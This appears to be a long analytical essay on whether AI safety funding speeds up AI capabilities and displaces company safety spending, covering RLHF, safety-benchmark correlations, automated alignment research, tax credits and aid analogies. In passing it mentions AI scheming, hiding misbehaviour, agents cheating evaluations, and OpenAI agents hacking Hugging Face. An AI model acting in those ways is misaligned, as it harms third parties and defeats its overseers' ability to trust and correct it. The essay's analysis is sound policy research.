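Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argues that imitation learning, which trains a model on good example answers, works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thinks holding back useful AI leads people to underestimate it, which makes progress more abrupt when they catch up.

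One commenter on the post disagreed strongly, pointing to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface and to the public's previous ignorance of what language models could do.

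Christiano's and the commenter's estimates were closer than they first seemed. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed that the release had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, partly because it had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight of those weeks.

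Two of OpenAI's earlier models offer a partial test. According to commenters, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano describes the difference in quality as modest. But both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of reinforcement learning than of human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

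Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF was neutral if companies would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. The point about timing also limits his own defence. If companies would have built RLHF two years later without him, his work added two years of more useful AI and two years of research on the method's flaws. The sooner they would have built it without him, the smaller both the harm and the benefit of his work.

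### A test for individual projects

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring a method's effect on general capability as well as on its safety goal, to check it against their safety-capabilities ratio. Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 70 on a capability test. One method raises the safety score to 70 and leaves capability unchanged. Another also raises the safety score to 70 but raises capability to 78. If safety scores normally rise by 1 point for each point of capability, the second method has added only 2 points of safety beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.

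Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers choose narrower goals. For example, a model can become more truthful by being more accurate, better calibrated (knowing how likely it is to be right), or more honest. Greater accuracy is a gain in capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. Some researchers object that they need stronger AI to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems.

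The test is useful but can miss spillovers that appear later. Early demonstrations of RLHF used video games and simulated robots, and it would have been hard to predict ChatGPT from scores on those tasks.

### Which safety scores rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to best capture the differences between the models. They compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

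| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Calibration (root mean squared error) | 0.20, with accuracy |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (BBQ Ambiguous) | −0.37 |
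| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The combined score accounts for 71 percent of the variation in the capability benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlates with the score at roughly 0.84. The benchmarks in the top four rows are therefore about as closely tied to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem, which lets a company present a bigger model as a safety advance, a practice they call safetywashing.

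The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, adds a term for uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. The more accurate model therefore gets a better score without being better calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy.

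### Tests since 2025

Newer studies find a weaker and less consistent link. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of LMArena as a safety benchmark, so researchers disagree about whether it measures capability or safety.

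Agents can also look safe because they are incompetent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones. General performance correlated strongly with taking a relevant action at a risky moment (0.91) but only weakly with choosing a safe action (0.24). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both scored about 53 percent on ordinary tasks, but when they acted, Claude chose safely 88 percent of the time and MobileAgent 31 percent. With only eight models, the 0.24 estimate is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81.

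*LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that among agents that use computers for long tasks, models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely, especially proprietary models. *LPS-Bench* suggests safety tuning as one likely reason, so the trend may partly reflect safety work by the companies that build the strongest models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily these results change. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Knowledge test scores correlated at 0.71 with overall accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with correctly recognising harmless records. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers tested just nine models. In a larger group of about 40 models, the more knowledgeable ones were slightly worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional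 scenarios (−0.16) but better at resisting jailbreaks (0.34). The jailbreak result has the opposite sign to the one in *Safetywashing*. When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the average correlations were close to zero.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models, including some of the newest, apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

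People disagree partly because "safety" covers many different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models very differently. Scores on BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that, apart from the three jailbreak tests, most of the benchmarks that don't correlate with capability don't correlate with each other either.

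### Why correlations don't show what funding does

A correlation between models' capability and safety scores doesn't show whether safety research raises capability. Suppose three models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 10, 20 and 30. Nobody has done any safety research, and the larger models do better on both tests, so the correlation is 1. If a funder then paid for research that added 5 points to every model's safety score and left capability alone, the correlation would still be 1. It would also be 1 if the research had instead raised every model's capability score by 10%.

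In real data, computing power is an obvious common cause. Ren and colleagues found that it predicted many safety scores about as well as general capability did. Developers also differ in how much they spend on both capability and safety. This could create a correlation across the industry even if neither affected the other, and it would fit the near-zero results Wang and colleagues found within companies.

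*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund that partly leaks into capability. The fund can tolerate more leakage if dangerous AI is far off, and less if a lot of safety work remains. The paper suggests paying only for projects whose correlation with capability, measured as Ren and colleagues did, is below a threshold. But that method gives a correlation for a benchmark, not for a project. A project that made models more honest would fail the test if it used TruthfulQA, while a training method that made models much more capable could pass if its inventors evaluated it on jailbreaks.

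Better evidence would come from training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one with the safety method and one without, and comparing their capability. A funder would also need to know whether the grant made the method possible, and how much later someone else would have found the method without it. The correlation studies do none of this, and the argument over RLHF is largely about how soon others would have developed it.

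### Automated safety research

AI systems can now do some safety research, and the tools for this are easier to reuse than most individual safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that try to fix ten faults in a small language model, one at a time. The faults include deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

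Five agents work in parallel on each fault. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposes a training method, writes the code, and trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent keeps trying for up to 48 hours. Another AI model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

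The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost around $960, plus the chips.

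In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

The study checked that the fixes didn't make models clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. A method that raised capability would still pass, so the check wouldn't reveal the kind of spillover that concerns Hendrycks and Mazeika.

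The same loop could serve capability research. An engineer would mainly have to replace the safety benchmarks with tests of skills such as maths and coding. Capability researchers had a similar loop five months earlier. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark such as a maths exam, and ten hours on one chip. In March, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use.

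Others have since improved the loop. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes systems that keep a record of what has worked and share useful data between attempts, much as Chen and colleagues' agents share their results. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks that developers can use to train a model directly in the skill of improving models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) searches for better training strategies and tests them on *PostTrainBench*.

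The safety study therefore probably added little to what capability researchers could already do. Its most reusable findings are about how to organise the agents. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score instead of 23 percent. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the figure from 29 to 21 percent. Each comparison uses single runs, but the findings would apply equally to agents that improve coding ability.

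Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may hide misbehaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks people can't easily check, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. If a safety grant pays for better general-purpose research agents, capability researchers could therefore gain more from them than safety researchers.

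### Which kinds of safety work spill over most?

The evidence supports only a rough ranking of which safety research adds most to capability. Training on human preferences belongs at the top, because companies use it to make their products more useful. General tools for automated research probably come next, although so far there is direct evidence only that they suit both safety and capability work, not that safety researchers' versions have sped up capability work.

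Research on truthfulness and on supervising stronger AI may also make AI much more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that many methods for supervising stronger AI are repackaged ways of improving capability, since researchers test them on question-answering benchmarks. But they inferred this from the benchmarks and didn't measure how each method affects a model.

Removing knowledge from a model that could help someone build a weapon probably has the smallest spillover, because its purpose is to take a capability away. Work on jailbreaks and calibration may also have little spillover, but the evidence is weaker, and the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability has changed sign between studies. *Safetywashing* didn't cover transparency research or the detection of anomalies and hidden backdoors, because those fields lacked established benchmarks. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports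 that one respondent feared forecasting AI capabilities would enable dangerous advances, but one response is too little evidence to rank forecasting.

Safety research could also make a model easier to misuse without raising its scores on capability benchmarks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI's behaviour in detail could help malicious users direct it, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk.

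The ranking could change as AI systems do more AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of systems they can't control, so alignment problems may slow progress in capability. Solving those problems would then remove the delay. Research on controlling very capable agents may therefore have a small spillover today and a large one later, even though it would also be the research needed most.

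## Does safety funding add to safety spending or replace it?

Safety funding probably does some of each, but nobody has measured how much. Replacement is most likely when the funded work protects a company's own products, because the company has good reasons to fund that work anyway. Many current grants go to universities and non-profits, in sums too small to change what a frontier developer can afford. The proposed tax credits would go directly to developers and could be much larger. Studies of research subsidies, foreign aid and civilian nuclear assistance give some idea of how much support ends up serving other purposes, but their estimates range from almost none to all of it.

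### From full addition to full replacement

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend 50 on safety work, and a foundation then contributes 20 toward that work. The laboratory can keep its own spending at 50, or it can cut that spending by up to 20, which is called crowding out.

| Cut in the laboratory's own spending | Total safety spending | Share of grant crowded out | Foundation's cost per extra unit of safety work |
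|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 65 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 2 |
| 15 | 55 | 75% | 4 |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | No extra work |

If a laboratory cuts its own safety spending when it receives a safety grant, it can move the amount it cut to other uses. If it cuts nothing, the grant adds fully to safety spending and can't pay for unsafe capability, although the research it funds might still contribute to that capability.

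A comparison with last year's spending can hide the cut. If the laboratory spent 40 last year and planned to spend 50 this year, the grant of 20 might lead it to stay at 40. Total safety spending would then be 60, only 10 more than without the grant, because the other 10 would replace money the laboratory had planned to spend. A foundation that saw the total rise from 40 to 60 could easily conclude that the grant had added all 20.

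Crowding out can also be negative. If the foundation pays for a promising test and the laboratory then hires people to use it, the laboratory's own spending might rise to 55.

### Work that companies would do anyway

A company that cares only about profit divides its spending so that the last dollar spent on safety earns as much as the last dollar spent on capability. Safety work earns money by preventing lawsuits, new regulation and damage to the brand. If outsiders do some of this work for free, the company's next dollar on safety earns less, so it moves money to capability until the two returns are equal again. On this argument, outside funding for commercially useful safety work adds very little to the total amount of safety work. If the outsiders publish their results, every developer that uses them can save money.

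The argument has been stronger since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies now have more commercial reason to contain and monitor their agents, so foundation funding for this work is more likely to replace company spending than it was a year earlier.

A related argument is that preventing a small accident may also prevent the reaction to it, because companies and governments do more about safety after visible accidents and less in quiet periods. This could happen even if no company would have done the preventive work itself. But it is a weak reason to avoid preventing accidents, because accidents do harm and governments may respond late or badly.

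Some safety work has little commercial value, such as ways to verify an international treaty, policy advocacy, and research on controlling systems far stronger than today's. Funding this work should replace less of what companies would have spent anyway. People disagree about which work belongs in this group. In a LessWrong thread, *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant argues that alignment is already commercially useful, because customers want agents that follow instructions and don't leak personal data or fake their test results. Another partly agrees, but doubts that this applies to mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or to preventing scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers. Work on scheming could become commercially useful too, because a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has an obvious reason to find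 out whether they are scheming.

The argument also assumes that a company captures the benefit of its safety research. Often it can't, because rivals can copy a published method for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the "appropriability problem". Companies will do too little of this research on their own, so funding it displaces less of their own spending.

A company may also want safety for its own sake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Such a company might spend the money a subsidy saves it on other safety work. But the duty doesn't specify how much the company must spend on safety, so a funder can't count on it doing so.

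OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that laboratories are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit a company's plans. If that is right, outside grants for theory mostly add to what OpenAI does. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves instead of leaving it to universities. As they do more of it, outside funding could replace more of their own spending.

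### Grants to outside researchers

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a large example of public funding for AI safety. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and chose 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

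One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system that would separate facts from opinions in its training data and use one component to check another's hypotheses. Another went to economists studying the incentives around deployed AI. Neither looks like routine work that a developer would have paid for this year. A third project, at Stanford, tests a more predictable way to train models and whether a related change could also make training faster and improve performance. A developer might well have wanted this work anyway.

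Companies can apply too, but the UK government's *The Alignment Project* says they face additional terms. A grant to a frontier developer could replace some of the developer's own safety spending, while a start-up with no safety budget has none to replace.

The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI are also among this programme's funders. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and says that its money didn't influence the choice of projects. Whether the gift added to total safety spending depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money. If it came out of OpenAI's internal safety budget, the gift only moved safety work from one place to another.

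The programme is small compared with what developers spend. Its £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every 18 hours in the first half of 2026. Even if the whole programme had replaced Anthropic's own safety work, it would have freed money equal to about 0.4 percent of the company's compute spending in those six months.

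Funding through the Alignment Project may not grow soon. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was due to open. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Philanthropic funders make a similar case for paying outsiders. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that the major laboratories fund established researchers but don't focus on training newcomers, and that small non-profits and universities are better suited to exploring new methods. If companies wouldn't have trained these people, the grants don't directly replace company spending. But the grants may still save companies money later, because some of the fund's past grantees have gone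 on to work with or for major laboratories that didn't pay for their training.

### Tax credits and other rewards for developers

Tax credits pay the developer, so they can replace its own spending much more easily. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25 percent credit. To qualify, a company must invest more than it spent on safety and security the previous year. It must also publish its findings, with exceptions for security, and maintain a public policy on how it will manage risk as its AI improves.

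The proposal's short text leaves unclear whether the credit covers only the increase in a laboratory's safety spending or, once spending has risen, all of it. Suppose a laboratory raises its safety spending from 50 to 60. If the credit covers only the increase, the laboratory gets 2.5. If it covers all 60, the laboratory gets 15, which pays for the extra 10 of safety work and leaves 5 more than before to spend on anything it likes.

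Paying only for the increase in spending avoids that windfall, but the baseline moves each year, so the credit works something like an interest-free loan. An extra $1 million of safety spending earns the company $250,000 this year but can reduce next year's credit by the same amount. The general US credit for research and development (R&D) had a similar flaw when it began in 1981, because it rewarded spending above the average of the previous three years. Congress replaced that moving baseline in 1989.

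Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers could cost those developers far more than the fines in current American laws. If Anthropic's safety research uses about $700 million of compute a year, as its sample week suggests, a 25 percent credit on all of it would be worth about $175 million a year, or about 175 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

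But a developer can only lose a credit that it has claimed, so the threat is weakest for companies that do almost no safety research, which may need it most. An earlier draft, Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), also proposed tax surcharges on developers whose AI endangers the public. The surcharges would reach companies that never claimed the credit.

Arbel calls a wider set of rewards "catalytic regulation" and thinks they are more realistic than mandates in current American politics. Besides the research credit, he suggests tax credits for customers who buy certified AI, priority in government purchasing, and a presidential medal for safety research. The table compares how these and the other programmes might free a developer's own money for other uses.

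| Funding or reward | Who receives it | Could it free a developer's own money? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project grants | Universities, non-profits and some companies | Yes, where they replace work the developer would have paid for |
| Philanthropic training grants | New researchers | A little, by reducing the cost of training staff |
| ARI's tax credit | Developers | Yes, especially if it covers existing spending |
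| Credit with recapture | Developers | Yes, until the government takes it back |
| Credits for customers, or government purchasing priority | Customers, and developers through extra sales | Yes, by raising revenue from certified systems |
| Safety medal | Developers | No, unless it brings in customers or cheaper staff |

Arbel compares the research credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, so in his view the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of new drugs followed. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that rich AI companies don't need subsidies, but it doesn't show how much of the spending was new, because the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales.

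He also considers the objection that companies will relabel capability research as safety research. He replies that they already have such strong incentives to invest in capability that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. This answers the concern about fraud better than the concern about crowding out, because a company can crowd out safety spending without a scheme, just by approving a slightly smaller safety budget than it would have without the credit. But if companies already invest as much in capability as they want to, the money this frees will mostly go to shareholders, as it did for the firm that could raise capital freely.

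### What do developers spend on safety?

Measuring crowding out at a laboratory would require its planned safety budget, its actual safety budget and the grants it received. Public figures for the largest developers are far less complete. Anthropic's figure for safety work, 6 percent of research and development compute, excludes salaries and covers only one week in July, so it can't show a trend.

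Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making AI powerful as in making it safe. Anthropic's figure implies a ratio of at most about 16 to 1 within its research compute. Both claims could be true, since the ratio may be much higher elsewhere and each claim depends on what counts as safety.

Company accounts give totals that don't separate safety spending from capability spending. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, takes the research and development compute spending of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market documents. Similarly, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

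A company's promise to fund safety work isn't a reliable guide to what it will spend either. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give a new safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. According to Arbel, the team got only 1 to 2 percent. If a foundation had started funding the same work that year, someone comparing OpenAI's spending before and after the grant might have blamed the grant for a shortfall caused by OpenAI's own change of priorities.

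Researchers have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) warns that the count is accurate but may be a poor measure of what matters, the share of effort that goes to safety. A laboratory that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret could look as if it did only safety research.

### How much new research do subsidies buy?

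R&D tax credits are the closest precedent for a safety tax credit. *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (Hall and Van Reenen, 2000) reviewed the evidence and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of additional research. This corresponds to the row with no crowding out in the laboratory example.

A subsidy can take years to have its full effect on research spending. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine rich countries that changed their tax rules at different times between 1979 and 1997. A 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by about 1 percent in the short run and about 10 percent in the long run.

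Suppose a laboratory spends 50 on safety research. Using the short-run figure, total spending on that research rises to 50.5, of which the government pays about 5 and the laboratory about 45.5. The laboratory therefore spends 4.5 less than before, so about 90 percent of the subsidy replaces its own spending. In the long run, total spending rises to 55, of which the government pays 5.5 and the laboratory 49.5, so less than a tenth of the subsidy replaces the laboratory's spending. If safety research responded in the same way, most of the replacement would happen early, and the subsidy might add little research in time if very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

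These studies mostly measure what companies report as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a policy that cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24 percent of the research these firms reported. Safety work is harder to distinguish from capability work than research is from administration, so relabelling could easily be worse for a safety credit. ARI's list of qualifying subjects includes privacy and human-AI collaboration, which companies already work on to improve their products.

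Some research funding also goes into higher pay, and this might happen with safety funding because safety researchers are scarce. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that government research spending raised scientists' wages, and that estimates that ignore this could overstate the extra research by 30 to 50 percent.

Results for grants are more mixed. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that grants from an American programme for small businesses replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off for Department of Energy grants. It found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital afterwards, probably because the firm couldn't otherwise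 afford to build and test a prototype. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, so Howell's result probably applies better to safety start-ups.

None of these studies measures what firms did with the money that subsidies freed. They can suggest how much of a safety credit would pay for new safety work, but not how much of the rest would go to unsafe capability.

### Does foreign aid pay for armies?

Collier and Hoeffler (2007) asked a similar question about foreign aid in *Unintended Consequences*. Donors want to pay for schools and clinics, but a government that no longer has to pay for them can buy weapons with the money it saves. They estimated how countries' military spending depends on wars and other threats, income, neighbours' military spending, and aid. In his book *The Bottom Billion* (2007), Collier estimates that around 11 percent of aid ends up in military budgets, and that aid pays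 for about 40 percent of Africa's military spending.

Both figures can be true because aid is large compared with African military budgets. If a country receives 100 in aid and 11 leaks into a military budget of 27.5, the leak funds 40 percent of that budget. Today's AI safety grants are so small compared with a frontier developer's budget that even a leak of 100 percent would be negligible. A leak from a national tax credit could be noticeable, but it would still not reach 40 percent of what a developer spends on capability.

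Collier and Hoeffler also found that countries respond to their neighbours' military spending. Aid diverted into one country's military budget can therefore raise military spending across a region. Racing AI developers may react to each other in a similar way.

The main difficulty is establishing causation, because donors don't hand out aid at random. A country that faces a threat, for example, may receive more aid from its allies and also buy more weapons. The average effect may also hide large differences between recipients. *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (Kono and Montinola, 2013) argues that autocracies are more likely than democracies to divert development aid to the military. The equivalent question for AI is who inside a company controls the money that a subsidy frees, and whether anyone can object to how they spend it.

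Research on health aid measures crowding out more directly. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu et al., 2010) estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. On a grant of 20, the cut would be 8.6 to 22.8. When the aid went to non-governmental organisations instead, governments' own health spending tended to rise.

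This seems to support funding universities and non-profits instead of developers. But *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) found that the evidence of displacement depended on outliers and on how earlier researchers had filled in missing data. If health spending in whole countries is this hard to measure, a funder shouldn't expect a precise estimate for a few AI companies that define safety differently.

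### Did peaceful nuclear help lead to weapons?

Civilian nuclear assistance shows how help can spread a dangerous capability without freeing much money. Countries received reactors, materials and training for electricity and research, and some of this was also useful for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that this is because assistance makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident of success.

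Critics argued that the wish for weapons may explain the agreements, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help. Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate these explanations statistically. Critics also doubted that all nuclear help should be grouped together. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) emphasises a narrower kind, such as bomb designs or uranium enrichment plants, which implies that training people to run a power station matters much less.

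*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. The programmes increased technical ability, but they also made a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gave the country more to lose from sanctions.

For AI, this dispute is more relevant to technical spillovers than to budgets. Funding general methods of training agents is more like sharing enrichment technology than funding treaty verification is. But many countries that received nuclear assistance had little expertise of their own, whereas frontier developers already know how to build powerful AI, so they would learn less about it from most safety grants.

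Miller's point about detection may apply better to AI. Nuclear assistance often came with inspectors, and a safety grant or tax credit could likewise require a developer to open its safety budget and unreleased models to outside auditors. The funder might then learn how much of the developer's own safety spending its money had replaced, and the developer would find it harder to hide unsafe work.
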